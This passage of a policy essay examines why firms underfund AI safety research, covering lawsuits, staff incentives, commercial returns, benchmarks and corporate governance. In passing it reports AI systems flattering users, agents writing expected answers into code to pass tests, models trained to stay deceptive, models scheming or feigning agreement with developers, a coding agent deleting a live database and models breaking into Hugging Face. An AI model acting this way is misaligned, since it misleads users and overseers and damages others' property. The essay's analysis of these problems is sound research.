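OpenAI and the states disagree about whether the sycophancy was a mistake, as OpenAI said of the April update, or a strategy. That may matter a great deal in court, but it matters less to premise 3, because a firm that rewards its models for answers people like can end up with flattery whether or not anyone there wants it. The lawsuits do make flattery more expensive, which raises the private return on research to prevent it.

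### Harms that users may not complain about

People may also be content with a product that slowly makes them worse off. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) argues that AI developers and researchers have overlooked two such harms, deskilling and addiction. Deskilling is the gradual loss of abilities that people stop practicing because an AI system does the work. Addiction is compulsive use that continues despite serious harm, though generative AI addiction is not yet a formal diagnosis.

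To see which risks developers focus on, researchers collected technical reports and similar documents on seven series of models released from 2022 to 2025, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama. They searched for keywords on each type of risk, then checked by hand that the words were used in the relevant sense. A topic counted if the developer discussed the risk, tested for it or aimed to reduce it. The documents covered discrimination and hate speech from the beginning, and cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction gained attention in the last two years. Deskilling and addiction received very little attention.

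A search of the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences found that more than 2,000 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 concerned safety, but only ten dealt with cognitive and mental health. From 2022 to 2025, the search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

These counts miss unpublished work, and there were too many conference papers to check by hand. The published keyword list also leaves out "sycophancy", so papers on flattery could go uncounted. Firms haven't ignored the subject entirely. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks. People who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialize less.

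Chalkidis and Søgaard give five explanations for the neglect, though they say the list rests heavily on their own perception. In their view, companies first deal with risks that the law already covers, and they favor work that makes a product feel useful, trustworthy and comfortable. Some harms are also harder to detect, since dependence may emerge only over many conversations, while a slur is visible in a single answer. Researchers prefer problems with ready-made data on which they can expect quick progress. Lastly, academics tend to follow the industry's agenda because the industry has the money, computing power and talent.

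The counts can't show how much of the neglect is due to customer signals and how much to difficulty. The commercial explanation fits one remedy particularly well. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that chatbots should encourage or even force heavy users to take breaks, which would reduce traffic. They point out that free plans already cut people off after a certain amount of use, for financial reasons. A flat monthly subscription complicates the commercial explanation, because each extra answer adds to the firm's computing costs but brings in no extra fee. The firm would gain from less use per subscriber, as long as those subscribers didn't cancel.

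The evidence of harm is also still weak. Most studies are one-time surveys in which people describe their own habits, so it is hard to tell whether AI caused the problem or attracted people who already had it. One exception is an observational study in which doctors became substantially worse at colonoscopies after regular exposure to AI assistance. The doctors were the users, but a missed tumor would harm the patient.

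### When the harmed person is not a user

A patient can't give the AI system a thumbs-down, and may never learn that the doctor relied on it. Harm to outsiders can influence a firm the way user complaints influenced OpenAI only if the firm learns of the harm some other way and loses something because of it.

A school shooting in Canada shows how difficult this can be even when the firm has been warned. OpenAI's safety system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and the company closed the account in June 2025 without telling the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district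 have filed 41 suits. The plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for notifying the police.

OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons for setting a high threshold for reporting users to the police, since false alarms can send officers to innocent people's homes. But customer satisfaction also favors a high threshold. Users may leave if they fear that a chatbot will report them, while the people a report would protect mostly have no relationship with the company.

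Publicity can make up for some of this. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter regretting that the company had not alerted the authorities. On December 3, a federal judge ordered most of the conversations into the public record over OpenAI's objections, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Customers who care about strangers can now see more of what happened and decide whether to stay.

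The lawsuits could have a stronger effect, but only if OpenAI is legally liable for harm to outsiders. The company has asked the court to dismiss all 41. It argues that it is not a licensed psychotherapist with a duty to protect third parties, that the conversations are constitutionally protected speech, and that ChatGPT is an online service, so product liability law doesn't cover it. It has taken a similar position on a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports its argument that a chatbot isn't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime. If courts accept these defenses, a firm could lose more by annoying a subscriber than by contributing to an outsider's death.

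Copyright is an encouraging precedent for protecting people outside the conversation. In the Wan case, the family's lawyers point out that OpenAI's Model Spec forbids reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user wants, while its guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. Many copyright owners take no part in the conversation, and users would often be happier if the chatbot ignored them. The stricter rule may exist because owners can recognize a copy of their work and have a well-established right to sue. Strauss and colleagues mentioned nearly 30 copyright suits against AI developers in their 2025 paper.

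A company can also identify the damage when someone else's AI system breaks into its computers. California has sued OpenAI over a July 2026 attack in which experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (tv3.lt, *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem all major AI developers face.

In all these cases, we can identify the injured party and the AI system involved. But the voters who received the campaign's tailored messages may not know that an AI system wrote them, or that other people received different ones. Even if they found out, each would have trouble proving that a message changed their vote, and the campaign, which is the firm's only customer here, would still be satisfied.

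## What presses on safety researchers inside a firm

Voters misled by a campaign's messages are unlikely to complain to the firm whose model wrote the messages, so someone at the firm would have to look for the harm. Whether anyone does depends partly on how the firm rewards its researchers and what it could lose if they find something. These staff incentives, part of premise 3, can hold back research on public-interest risks even when executives sincerely want it.

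### Rewards for work that is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when it can measure only some of them well. A bonus makes people work harder, but it also shifts their attention towards whatever earns the bonus. One of their examples was paying teachers according to students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

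Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety researcher can spend each day on either product faults or a rare public risk. A day on faults produces 1 unit of value for society, and the firm always credits the researcher for it. A day on the public risk produces 5 units, but the firm credits the researcher for them only one time in ten, because there is little evidence of a disaster that was prevented. The average credit for that day is therefore 0.5 units. A researcher who wants a promotion will spend all 20 working days of the month on faults and produce 20 units of value instead of 100.

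The firm could double the credit for public-risk work, so that either kind of day earned 1 on average. But the researcher would then be gambling, with a 12% chance of ending the month with no credit at all. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the risk in a reward for one task costs the worker

½·r·α²·σ²

where r measures how much the worker dislikes risk, α is the reward per unit of measured performance, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Because the reward is squared, doubling it quadruples the cost of the risk.

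Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, even when good measures exist for some of the work. The harder it is to measure one task, the less an employer should reward other tasks that compete for the same hours. A researcher on a fixed salary has no financial reason to study product faults rather than public risks, and might study public risks out of interest or conscience. The employer can also put the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak ones. A job on a safety team with its own standards for promotion is roughly the second kind.

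The model assumes that the employer wants both tasks done. A firm that values public-risk research only for its private return has less reason to correct the imbalance.

*Bridging Boundaries* (Menking, Elswah and colleagues, 2025), a paper about research on online abuse, reports that technology companies do use measures of this kind. A researcher's promotion, raise or stock may depend on the number of studies completed each quarter, or on their effect on revenue and user retention. Menking and colleagues drew on their own experience, not a survey, and they mention exceptions such as Microsoft's research lab in Cambridge. Universities have measurable targets too: publications, citations and grants. An academic may therefore avoid studying a public risk if the work would take years and yield one paper. This might help explain why Strauss and colleagues found so little university research on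 high-stakes uses.

### How responsible-AI staff win priority

Some employees get such work done despite these incentives. *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (Wang, Datta and Dickerson, 2024) draws on 2023 interviews with 16 people from 13 companies about work on fairness, bias and AI ethics. Most of the companies were in fields such as finance, health care and entertainment, and few if any were building general-purpose models.

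Every interviewee named fear of bad press as a motive, and nearly all named legal compliance. Several kept a list of other companies' public failures to show to reluctant colleagues. They also had more success when they paired a number with a real user's story, or added a fairness fix to a change that engineers were already making. When one team wanted as much data as possible, an interviewee persuaded it that people would share more with a system they understood. The same person described the job as guiding projects rather than blocking them.

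These tactics work best for research that resembles product improvement. Researchers who found that the company shouldn't release the system at all would have a hard time presenting that finding as a way to collect more data. One interviewee doubted that any company would care much about fairness until neglecting it cost money.

The interviewees described burnout and unpaid extra work that did little for their careers. A company often has only one responsible-AI team, so an employee who falls out with its manager can't move to another. Wang and colleagues also summarize an earlier study in which Ali and colleagues found that product launches took priority over ethics work, that staff struggled to quantify ethics, and that frequent reorganizations destroyed knowledge. The difficulty of quantifying ethics resembles the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

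Wang and colleagues recruited interviewees through personal networks, social media and referrals, and asked mainly about what had worked. Their results are therefore better evidence of how people win these arguments than of how often they win.

### Approval, stock, reorganization and tests

Firms commonly review their employees' research before publication. In late 2020, Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Gebru set conditions for staying. Google said it accepted her resignation, and she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored relevant work and that the authors had submitted it for review only a day before the deadline. The paper appeared in 2021 with Gebru among its authors. A reviewer may have good scholarly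 grounds for objecting to a paper, but outsiders have trouble trusting that judgment when the paper criticizes technology the reviewer's employer sells.

Researchers who own stock in their firm have a financial interest in what they find. Someone with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 if publishing a damaging result lowers the firm's value by 5%. They would also lose money if the firm caused a disaster, so owning stock does not always discourage publishing, but the loss from publishing comes sooner and is more certain.

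OpenAI once used equity to discourage criticism directly. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to disparage the company. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested equity. The company then told former employees that it would not do so and released most of them from the agreement. In June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking firms to give up such agreements and protect staff who warn the public about risks.

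A reorganization can end the separation between safety and product work that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to work on generative AI. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. The move may bring safety knowledge closer to the products, but it also puts the researchers under managers who have products to launch. Six months later, OpenAI dissolved its team on controlling future AI systems, just after the team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned.

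Firms also largely decide which tests their models must pass. The employees who felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, had no failed sycophancy test to point to. That same month OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities tracked under its safety framework and said it would instead restrict political campaigning and investigate misuse, among other measures. Those measures might work better than a test before release, since much of the danger depends on who uses the model. But a researcher who found that a new model was unusually good at changing people's votes could no longer rely on the framework to delay it. Outside audits would take some of these choices away from the firm, though its own staff may know best where a new model is likely to fail.

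### The incentive not to know

A firm may prefer that nobody run a test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a danger in a model would cost outsiders $500 million and the firm could remove it for $40 million. If the firm never investigates, it expects to pay $20 million in damages. If it finds the danger and does nothing, it expects to pay $60 million, because a court will treat it more harshly for ignoring a known risk. So if it investigates, it will fix the problem for $40 million, which is good for society but leaves the firm $20 million worse off than if it had never looked.

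The law can remove this incentive by punishing ignorance too. If the court held that the firm should have investigated and made it pay the full $60 million whether or not it knew about the danger, the firm would do better to look for the danger and fix it.

Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers, and only one was mainly about model organisms, which are models deliberately made to misbehave. They saw legal and regulatory risk in this research, which may help explain why there was so little of it. The work's small value to products could also explain this.

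Even a weak lawsuit can reach discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, and one interviewee in Wang and colleagues' study said this could bring embarrassing things to light. Another worked for a company that did responsible-AI work but kept quiet about it because journalists might criticize whatever it had done. Some executives also feared setting a standard that people would later hold them to.

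Anthropic is a partial counterexample. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues there published a study of models they had trained to be deceptive, which generally remained deceptive after standard safety training. The company chose to publish alarming evidence about the kind of technology it sells. But the models were built for the experiment, so the study probably created less legal risk than the same finding about a product on sale would have.

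### Meta's research on harm to its users

Lawsuits over Facebook and Instagram have revealed more of Meta's internal documents than outsiders have seen from most AI developers. The documents concern social media, but Meta also builds general-purpose AI models, and its AI researchers may face similar pressures.

In 2020 Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happens when people stop using Facebook. According to a court filing that became public in November 2025, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then ended the study and dismissed the results as a product of negative media coverage. One employee compared staying silent to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. That objection is plausible, since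 people who know they have quit Facebook may report the improvement they expect to feel, but it would also have been a reason to design a better study.

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had steered staff away from research that could reveal harm to children in virtual reality. Meta called the claims nonsense and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, since the start of 2022. Those approvals don't rule out the allegation, because a company could approve many studies while discouraging the few most likely to reveal harm.

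In October 2026, *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* (Atkins, 2026) reported on newly unredacted filings in which Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effects on teenagers' health. The company had also set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a professor who links social media to a decline in mental health.

Meta has also been accused of hiding or ignoring research that it did carry out. Lawyers for 29 states said in August that the company had covered up findings that Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). One document presented in court described young users as "the best ones" and another described teenagers as "hooked" (The Irish Times, *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction*, 2026). Tennessee alleged in its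 own suit that Meta ignored its own research and put user engagement ahead of stronger safety measures (The News International, *Meta accused of disregarding teen harm research in landmark child safety trial*, 2026).

If these accusations are true, Meta's incentive to avoid knowledge didn't stop someone there from doing the research. The pressure seems to have come later, over whether to publish a finding, follow it up or change the product. But the plaintiffs chose the documents to win their cases, and we can't judge from a few hostile sentences how Meta treated its research as a whole.

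Meta denies designing its platforms to addict young people. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying "we stand by our record" and pointing to more than a decade of work on safety tools. A Los Angeles jury nevertheless found Meta and YouTube negligent in March and awarded a young woman $6 million. In August Meta agreed to change Instagram and Facebook and to settlements worth up to $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory. The settlements don't prove the allegations about hidden research, but executives at other companies could respond to them by either acting sooner on what their researchers find or asking fewer questions.

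### What departing staff have said

Several researchers have publicly criticized AI firms upon leaving them, but they are a self-selected group. Satisfied employees have little reason to speak out, and some dissatisfied ones may stay silent to protect their stock or their chances of another job. Outsiders can learn from this testimony about a pressure they would otherwise miss, but not how many other employees feel it.

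WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI in 2025, described in his farewell message a tension between rigorous analysis and working as the company's advocate. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing towards self-improving AI and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and neither company immediately commented. Coxon had worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast body of text, and not on safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he called the safety work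 at the two companies inadequate for the pressure it was under, but did not call it fake.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon also told an interviewer he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected that to happen, though, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his stock there vested, so he had nothing to gain from its valuation, but he kept his OpenAI shares.

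Coxon's warning became harder to dismiss as a departing employee's grievance when Hubinger, a colleague who stayed and leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Skeptics suspect that such warnings partly serve to make the products seem powerful, a charge Coxon rejected.

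Other researchers left for different reasons. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, announced his resignation in July 2026 over a Pentagon contract that he said lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Google said it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, had left in February, warning that the world was in "peril". David Robinson, safety systems lead at OpenAI, resigned in October over the risks of rapid acceleration, as LADbible's *OpenAI safety expert quits* (2026) reported. He urged AI companies to learn from safety experts in other industries, according to Sky News Arabia's *باحث سابق في غوغل يحذر من خطر جائحة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*.

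Most of these people objected to the speed of development or to how a firm's technology might be used. Apart from Cunningham, they offer little direct evidence that managers blocked particular studies.

### The case for working inside a firm

Employees can examine a model before its release, when finding a serious fault may still delay the launch. They may also have computing power that no university could afford. Menking and colleagues note that academics lack company data and spend much of their time seeking grants, while industry researchers can run far larger studies. The advantage of working inside a company varies with the subject. Delaney and colleagues thought universities were well suited to interpretability research, because improving the methods doesn't require the largest models. But studying how a new model behaves with millions of users is very hard from outside.

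Employees can also change the product. An academic who had noticed GPT-4o's flattery could have published a paper about it, but OpenAI's staff were able to rewrite the model's instructions on a Sunday night. When a fault is urgent, being able to fix it directly may be more useful than independent studies.

It is less clear how much influence employees have when following their advice would mean losing an important contract. Before he resigned, Turner reportedly got more than 250 employees to support a petition and sent DeepMind's leadership a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon deal, but Google signed the deal.

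At a Stanford event in the autumn, Coxon said he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might have had more impact by doing safety research at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He also claimed that firms talk about slowing down only to keep staff from leaving en masse. He meant this as a criticism, but if he is right, researchers have some power over a firm as long as it needs them and believes they might leave.

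## When safety research pays for itself, and what a company's mission adds

Firms listen most to researchers whose work also makes them money. Defenders of the firms argue that safety research often does, because customers want AI systems that behave well, so premise 2 exaggerates the gap between private and social returns. They also reject premise 4, arguing that some founders started their firms to reduce AI risk.

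### How a safety technique made chatbots useful

RLHF is the defenders' best example. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems to pursue goals that nobody could write as a formula, since a slightly wrong formula can lead a system to do something useless or dangerous. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. About 900 answers, which took one person less than an hour, were enough to train the robot to do a backflip.

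The method later solved a commercial problem. A language model trained only to continue text may respond to a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained on human preferences, with 1.3 billion weights, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained in a similar way.

Any firm would now pay for preference training, whatever it thought about safety. But a firm interested only in profit might not have funded the backflip experiments, five years before there was a chatbot to sell. RLHF therefore supports the defenders' claim that a company's motives matter at least as strongly as their claim that markets reward safety research. Its success also had drawbacks, since useful chatbots brought in money and competitors, and training on users' approval later contributed to GPT-4o's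 flattery.

### Agents that nobody would buy

The commercial case for safety research is stronger for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as writing software or handling a company's email. A chatbot that misbehaves gives a bad answer, but an agent can leak a customer list. Agents can also fake their results. When programmers ask for code that passes certain tests, an agent may write the expected answers into the code instead of solving the problem.

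Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent saves a business $100 on each task but destroys valuable data once in 200 tasks, at a cost of $30,000. The average loss is $150 a task, so the business won't use it. If research cuts the failures to one in 1,000, the average loss falls to $30 and the business gains $70 a task. The AI company can charge for part of that gain, so the research pays for itself.

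If the data belonged to strangers with no claim against the business, the business would gain $100 a task from the original agent and have no reason to pay for the better one.

Defenders can reply that a firm can't easily build an agent that is careful only with its customers' property. *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal essay from Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behavior, extends this reasoning to catastrophic risk. Since late 2024, researchers have seen mild versions of failures that theorists predicted, including models that scheme or pretend to share their developers' aims. Customers have run into some of these failures too. In 2025, for example, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database. If future systems are scaled-up versions of today's, much of what developers learn by fixing such failures will carry over to them.

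By the essay's own account, nearly all of its argument depends on this assumption. The argument fails if controlling advanced AI requires a theoretical breakthrough. Customers would also rate an agent highly if it behaved well until it had a chance to escape supervision.

### A safety industry like cybersecurity

If customers will pay for safety, companies other than AI developers can sell it. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston gives the example of cybersecurity, which he describes as a $300 billion industry that makes online business possible rather than slowing it down. Ralston used to run the start-up investor Y Combinator and now runs a fund that backs AI safety companies, so he stands to gain if he is right.

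Many AI safety groups are nonprofits that depend on a few donors. One major donor, the FTX Future Fund, disappeared in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. BlueDot's *AI safety needs startups* argues that far more money is available from venture capital than from philanthropy, and that start-ups learn which safety measures are useful because they work inside the supply chain. Money may matter more as AI systems take over parts of the research. According to the Apollo essay, an organization could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027.

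The comparison with cybersecurity is weaker for harm to outsiders. A business that buys a firewall is largely protecting itself, though breach-notification laws and fines have also pushed businesses to take more care with other people's data. In air travel, Ralston's other example, the passengers at risk are the people buying the tickets. He concedes that the profit motive alone is unlikely to solve some of the gravest dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten human existence, authoritarian rule made permanent by surveillance, and a society that can no longer agree on what is real. Those are mostly public-interest risks, and he wants public investment and international cooperation to address them.

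A safety company can also drift away from safety. The Apollo essay describes an organization that starts by selling safety tests to AI developers, who also want capability tests and practice tasks for training more capable models. Those sell better, and each step away from safety has a respectable excuse, such as using the extra revenue to support the safety budget. The author admits to worrying personally about this kind of reasoning. *AI safety needs startups* treats Anthropic as the strongest example of this drift, because it began as a safety company and now accelerates AI development. But it adds that there are too few cases to call drift a structural flaw.

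### Whether buyers, staff and insurers reward safety

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that much of the company's success comes from businesses wanting models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier.

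Those sales don't show what customers were paying for. Growth slowed in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing, attributes this largely to models that users found less useful than a rival's. A concern about how one model retained data may also have hurt sales. On that account, buyers reacted quickly to usefulness and perhaps to a risk to their own data. Isolating the value of safety would require comparing what businesses pay for two equally capable models with different safety records.

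Hiring could matter as much as sales. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300, with over $6.6 million in annual revenue for each employee. Losing one person wouldn't cost the firm $6.6 million, but a reputation that keeps scarce researchers from leaving is worth money. This gives the firm a reason to fund the research those employees care about, which may include work that customers never notice. Insurers could reward safety too, and the AI Underwriting Company already develops standards and insurance for agents. But insurers base premiums on claims their customers would have to pay, so harm that nobody can sue over won't affect the premium.

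In its IPO filing, Anthropic describes a private return on safety, warning that a failure to manage safety risks could damage its brand, business and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else, and he proposes a second prospectus for the public. The filing focuses on investors partly because securities law requires it to inform them.

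### Which topics pay

The commercial argument for safety research depends on the topic, so this section sorts topics by who would buy the results. The sorting below is rough, and a topic can move up as products change.

| Return | Research topics | Likely buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Pays now | Preference training; stopping agents from leaking data or faking results; resisting trick inputs; monitoring agents | Businesses that use AI |
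| May pay later | Interpretability; supervising systems that outperform people; detecting hidden aims | AI developers and large customers, if the methods become reliable |
| Pays no one | Effects on voters and other outsiders; accidents between different firms' systems; much of the theory of AI agents | None |

The Apollo essay is more optimistic about interpretability because the company Goodfire already builds tools for it. It agrees that theory has no business case and that most work on AI governance belongs in nonprofits. *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, written by someone who considered founding a company, also finds few easy opportunities outside cybersecurity and testing.

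Firms may underfund the middle group just because the return comes late. An investor who requires a 20% annual return values $100 million in ten years at about $16 million today. Buyers may also arrive too late if the method would prevent a catastrophe in year eight. Premise 2 therefore holds in a narrower form. It is weak for everyday failures of agents, uncertain for research on controlling advanced systems, and strong for harm to people who aren't customers.

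### When better products count as safety

Firms can also make profitable safety research look more like a public service than it is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, measured anything besides general ability. The title is their term for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety.

They took 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Each model's capability score was a weighted sum,

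c_i = Σ_j w_j·z_ij

where z_ij is model i's score on benchmark j, adjusted so that every benchmark has the same average and spread. A statistical method called principal component analysis chose the weights w_j that best captured the differences between models. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation. Ren and colleagues then checked whether a safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100% means an identical ranking and −100% means the reverse. The capability benchmarks themselves had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

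| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers suit human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | It answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users vote for its answers | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
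| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harmful behavior in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure what preference training aims to improve, so a firm could raise those scores just by building a larger model. GPQA is relevant because researchers use it in experiments on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. Ren and colleagues also say Google DeepMind misused a bias benchmark by reporting results on part of it as a safety measure, although the benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison and it mostly tracked capability.

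An improvement that correlates highly with capability can still help people, for example if more capable models spread fewer misconceptions. But it would have come from ordinary commercial work, so it shouldn't count as evidence of extra spending on safety. The negative correlations are more worrying for the defenders, because they suggest that some behavior got worse as the product got better.

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and later results are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10, where 1 is perfect, between models' popularity in Chatbot Arena and their tendency to behave safely, so more capable models were not reliably safer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that, in benchmarks for agents, some measures of accuracy at judging risk closely tracked general knowledge, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, but the ability to recognize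 harmless cases hardly did. An apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety, with a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared when the sample grew to 18, which is a reason for caution about results from Ren and colleagues' 26 models.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) studied 56 benchmarks and found that those with the same label generally ranked models alike if they tested capabilities, but not if they tested safety. Safety tests can disagree without being bad, since a concept such as fairness can have several parts. But if a hospital can't tell which of two models is safer, it has little reason to pay more for either.

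### What a public-benefit company may and must do

A firm's mission matters most for research that no one will buy. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Under Delaware law, directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated public purpose, though they largely decide how much weight to give each.

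Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to shareholders. Directors could therefore choose whether to fund a study of AI's effect on elections that would earn the company nothing.

Anthropic itself thought this form was inadequate. In its 2023 announcement *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it made an argument close to premise 2, warning that AI might create unprecedentedly large externalities. Its remedy was a trust of five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, who would eventually choose most of the company's board. Christiano was one of the first five trustees.

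The trust has since gained much of that power, with limits. Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that, under the arrangements for the stock market listing, the trust elects three of seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the three directors whom shareholders elect. The trust nominates the seventh director, but a committee that the founders are likely to control must agree. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, will sit on that committee.

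Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News that the trust can't make everyday decisions and might not be able to remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. In practice the mission depends mainly on seven founders. They may protect it very well, but the structure does more to shield their decisions from investors than to let anyone else correct their mistakes.

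OpenAI has stricter rules on paper. When it reorganized in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation kept control of the new public benefit corporation, with about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove its directors. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. A foundation committee can halt a release. The foundation also promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI, money that doesn't have to earn a private return. At first, however, the foundation and the corporation had almost the same directors.

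A board's legal power can have little effect in practice. OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but took him back within five days, after most employees threatened to leave.

The clearest recent case of a firm accepting a cost is Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, in which it refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons even though it could lose a $200 million contract and be labeled a supply-chain risk. The contract was worth about 0.6% of its revenue for nine months, though the label could have cost it much more. The dispute was about how a customer could use the models, not what researchers studied, and the founders might have refused even if they had run an ordinary corporation.

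The mission has not deterred investors. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some might discount the stock because of the company's duty to balance interests. Anthropic nevertheless priced its shares at $83 in November, above its own projected range, and they opened at $111.50. Investors may admire the mission, or they may not expect it to cost them much. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Boston 25 News the real test will come if public benefit becomes costly.

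Money is not the immediate obstacle. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, but had also committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make systems safe and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

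### The race to the top

Even one careful firm could improve safety across the industry if others copied it. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top" and says it can start one only by staying technically and commercially competitive. In such a race, a leading firm shows that a precaution is affordable, its rivals' employees and customers ask for the same, and eventually a regulator may require it of everyone.

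Leung (2019), in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, gave precedents from other industries. Companies that make DNA to order voluntarily began screening customers for malicious intent, and a few years later the practice became American policy. Early work by IBM and RSA helped establish national standards for encryption. Leung's argument relied on companies' self-interest, since they want to avoid clumsy regulation and public anger and need a functioning world to do business in.

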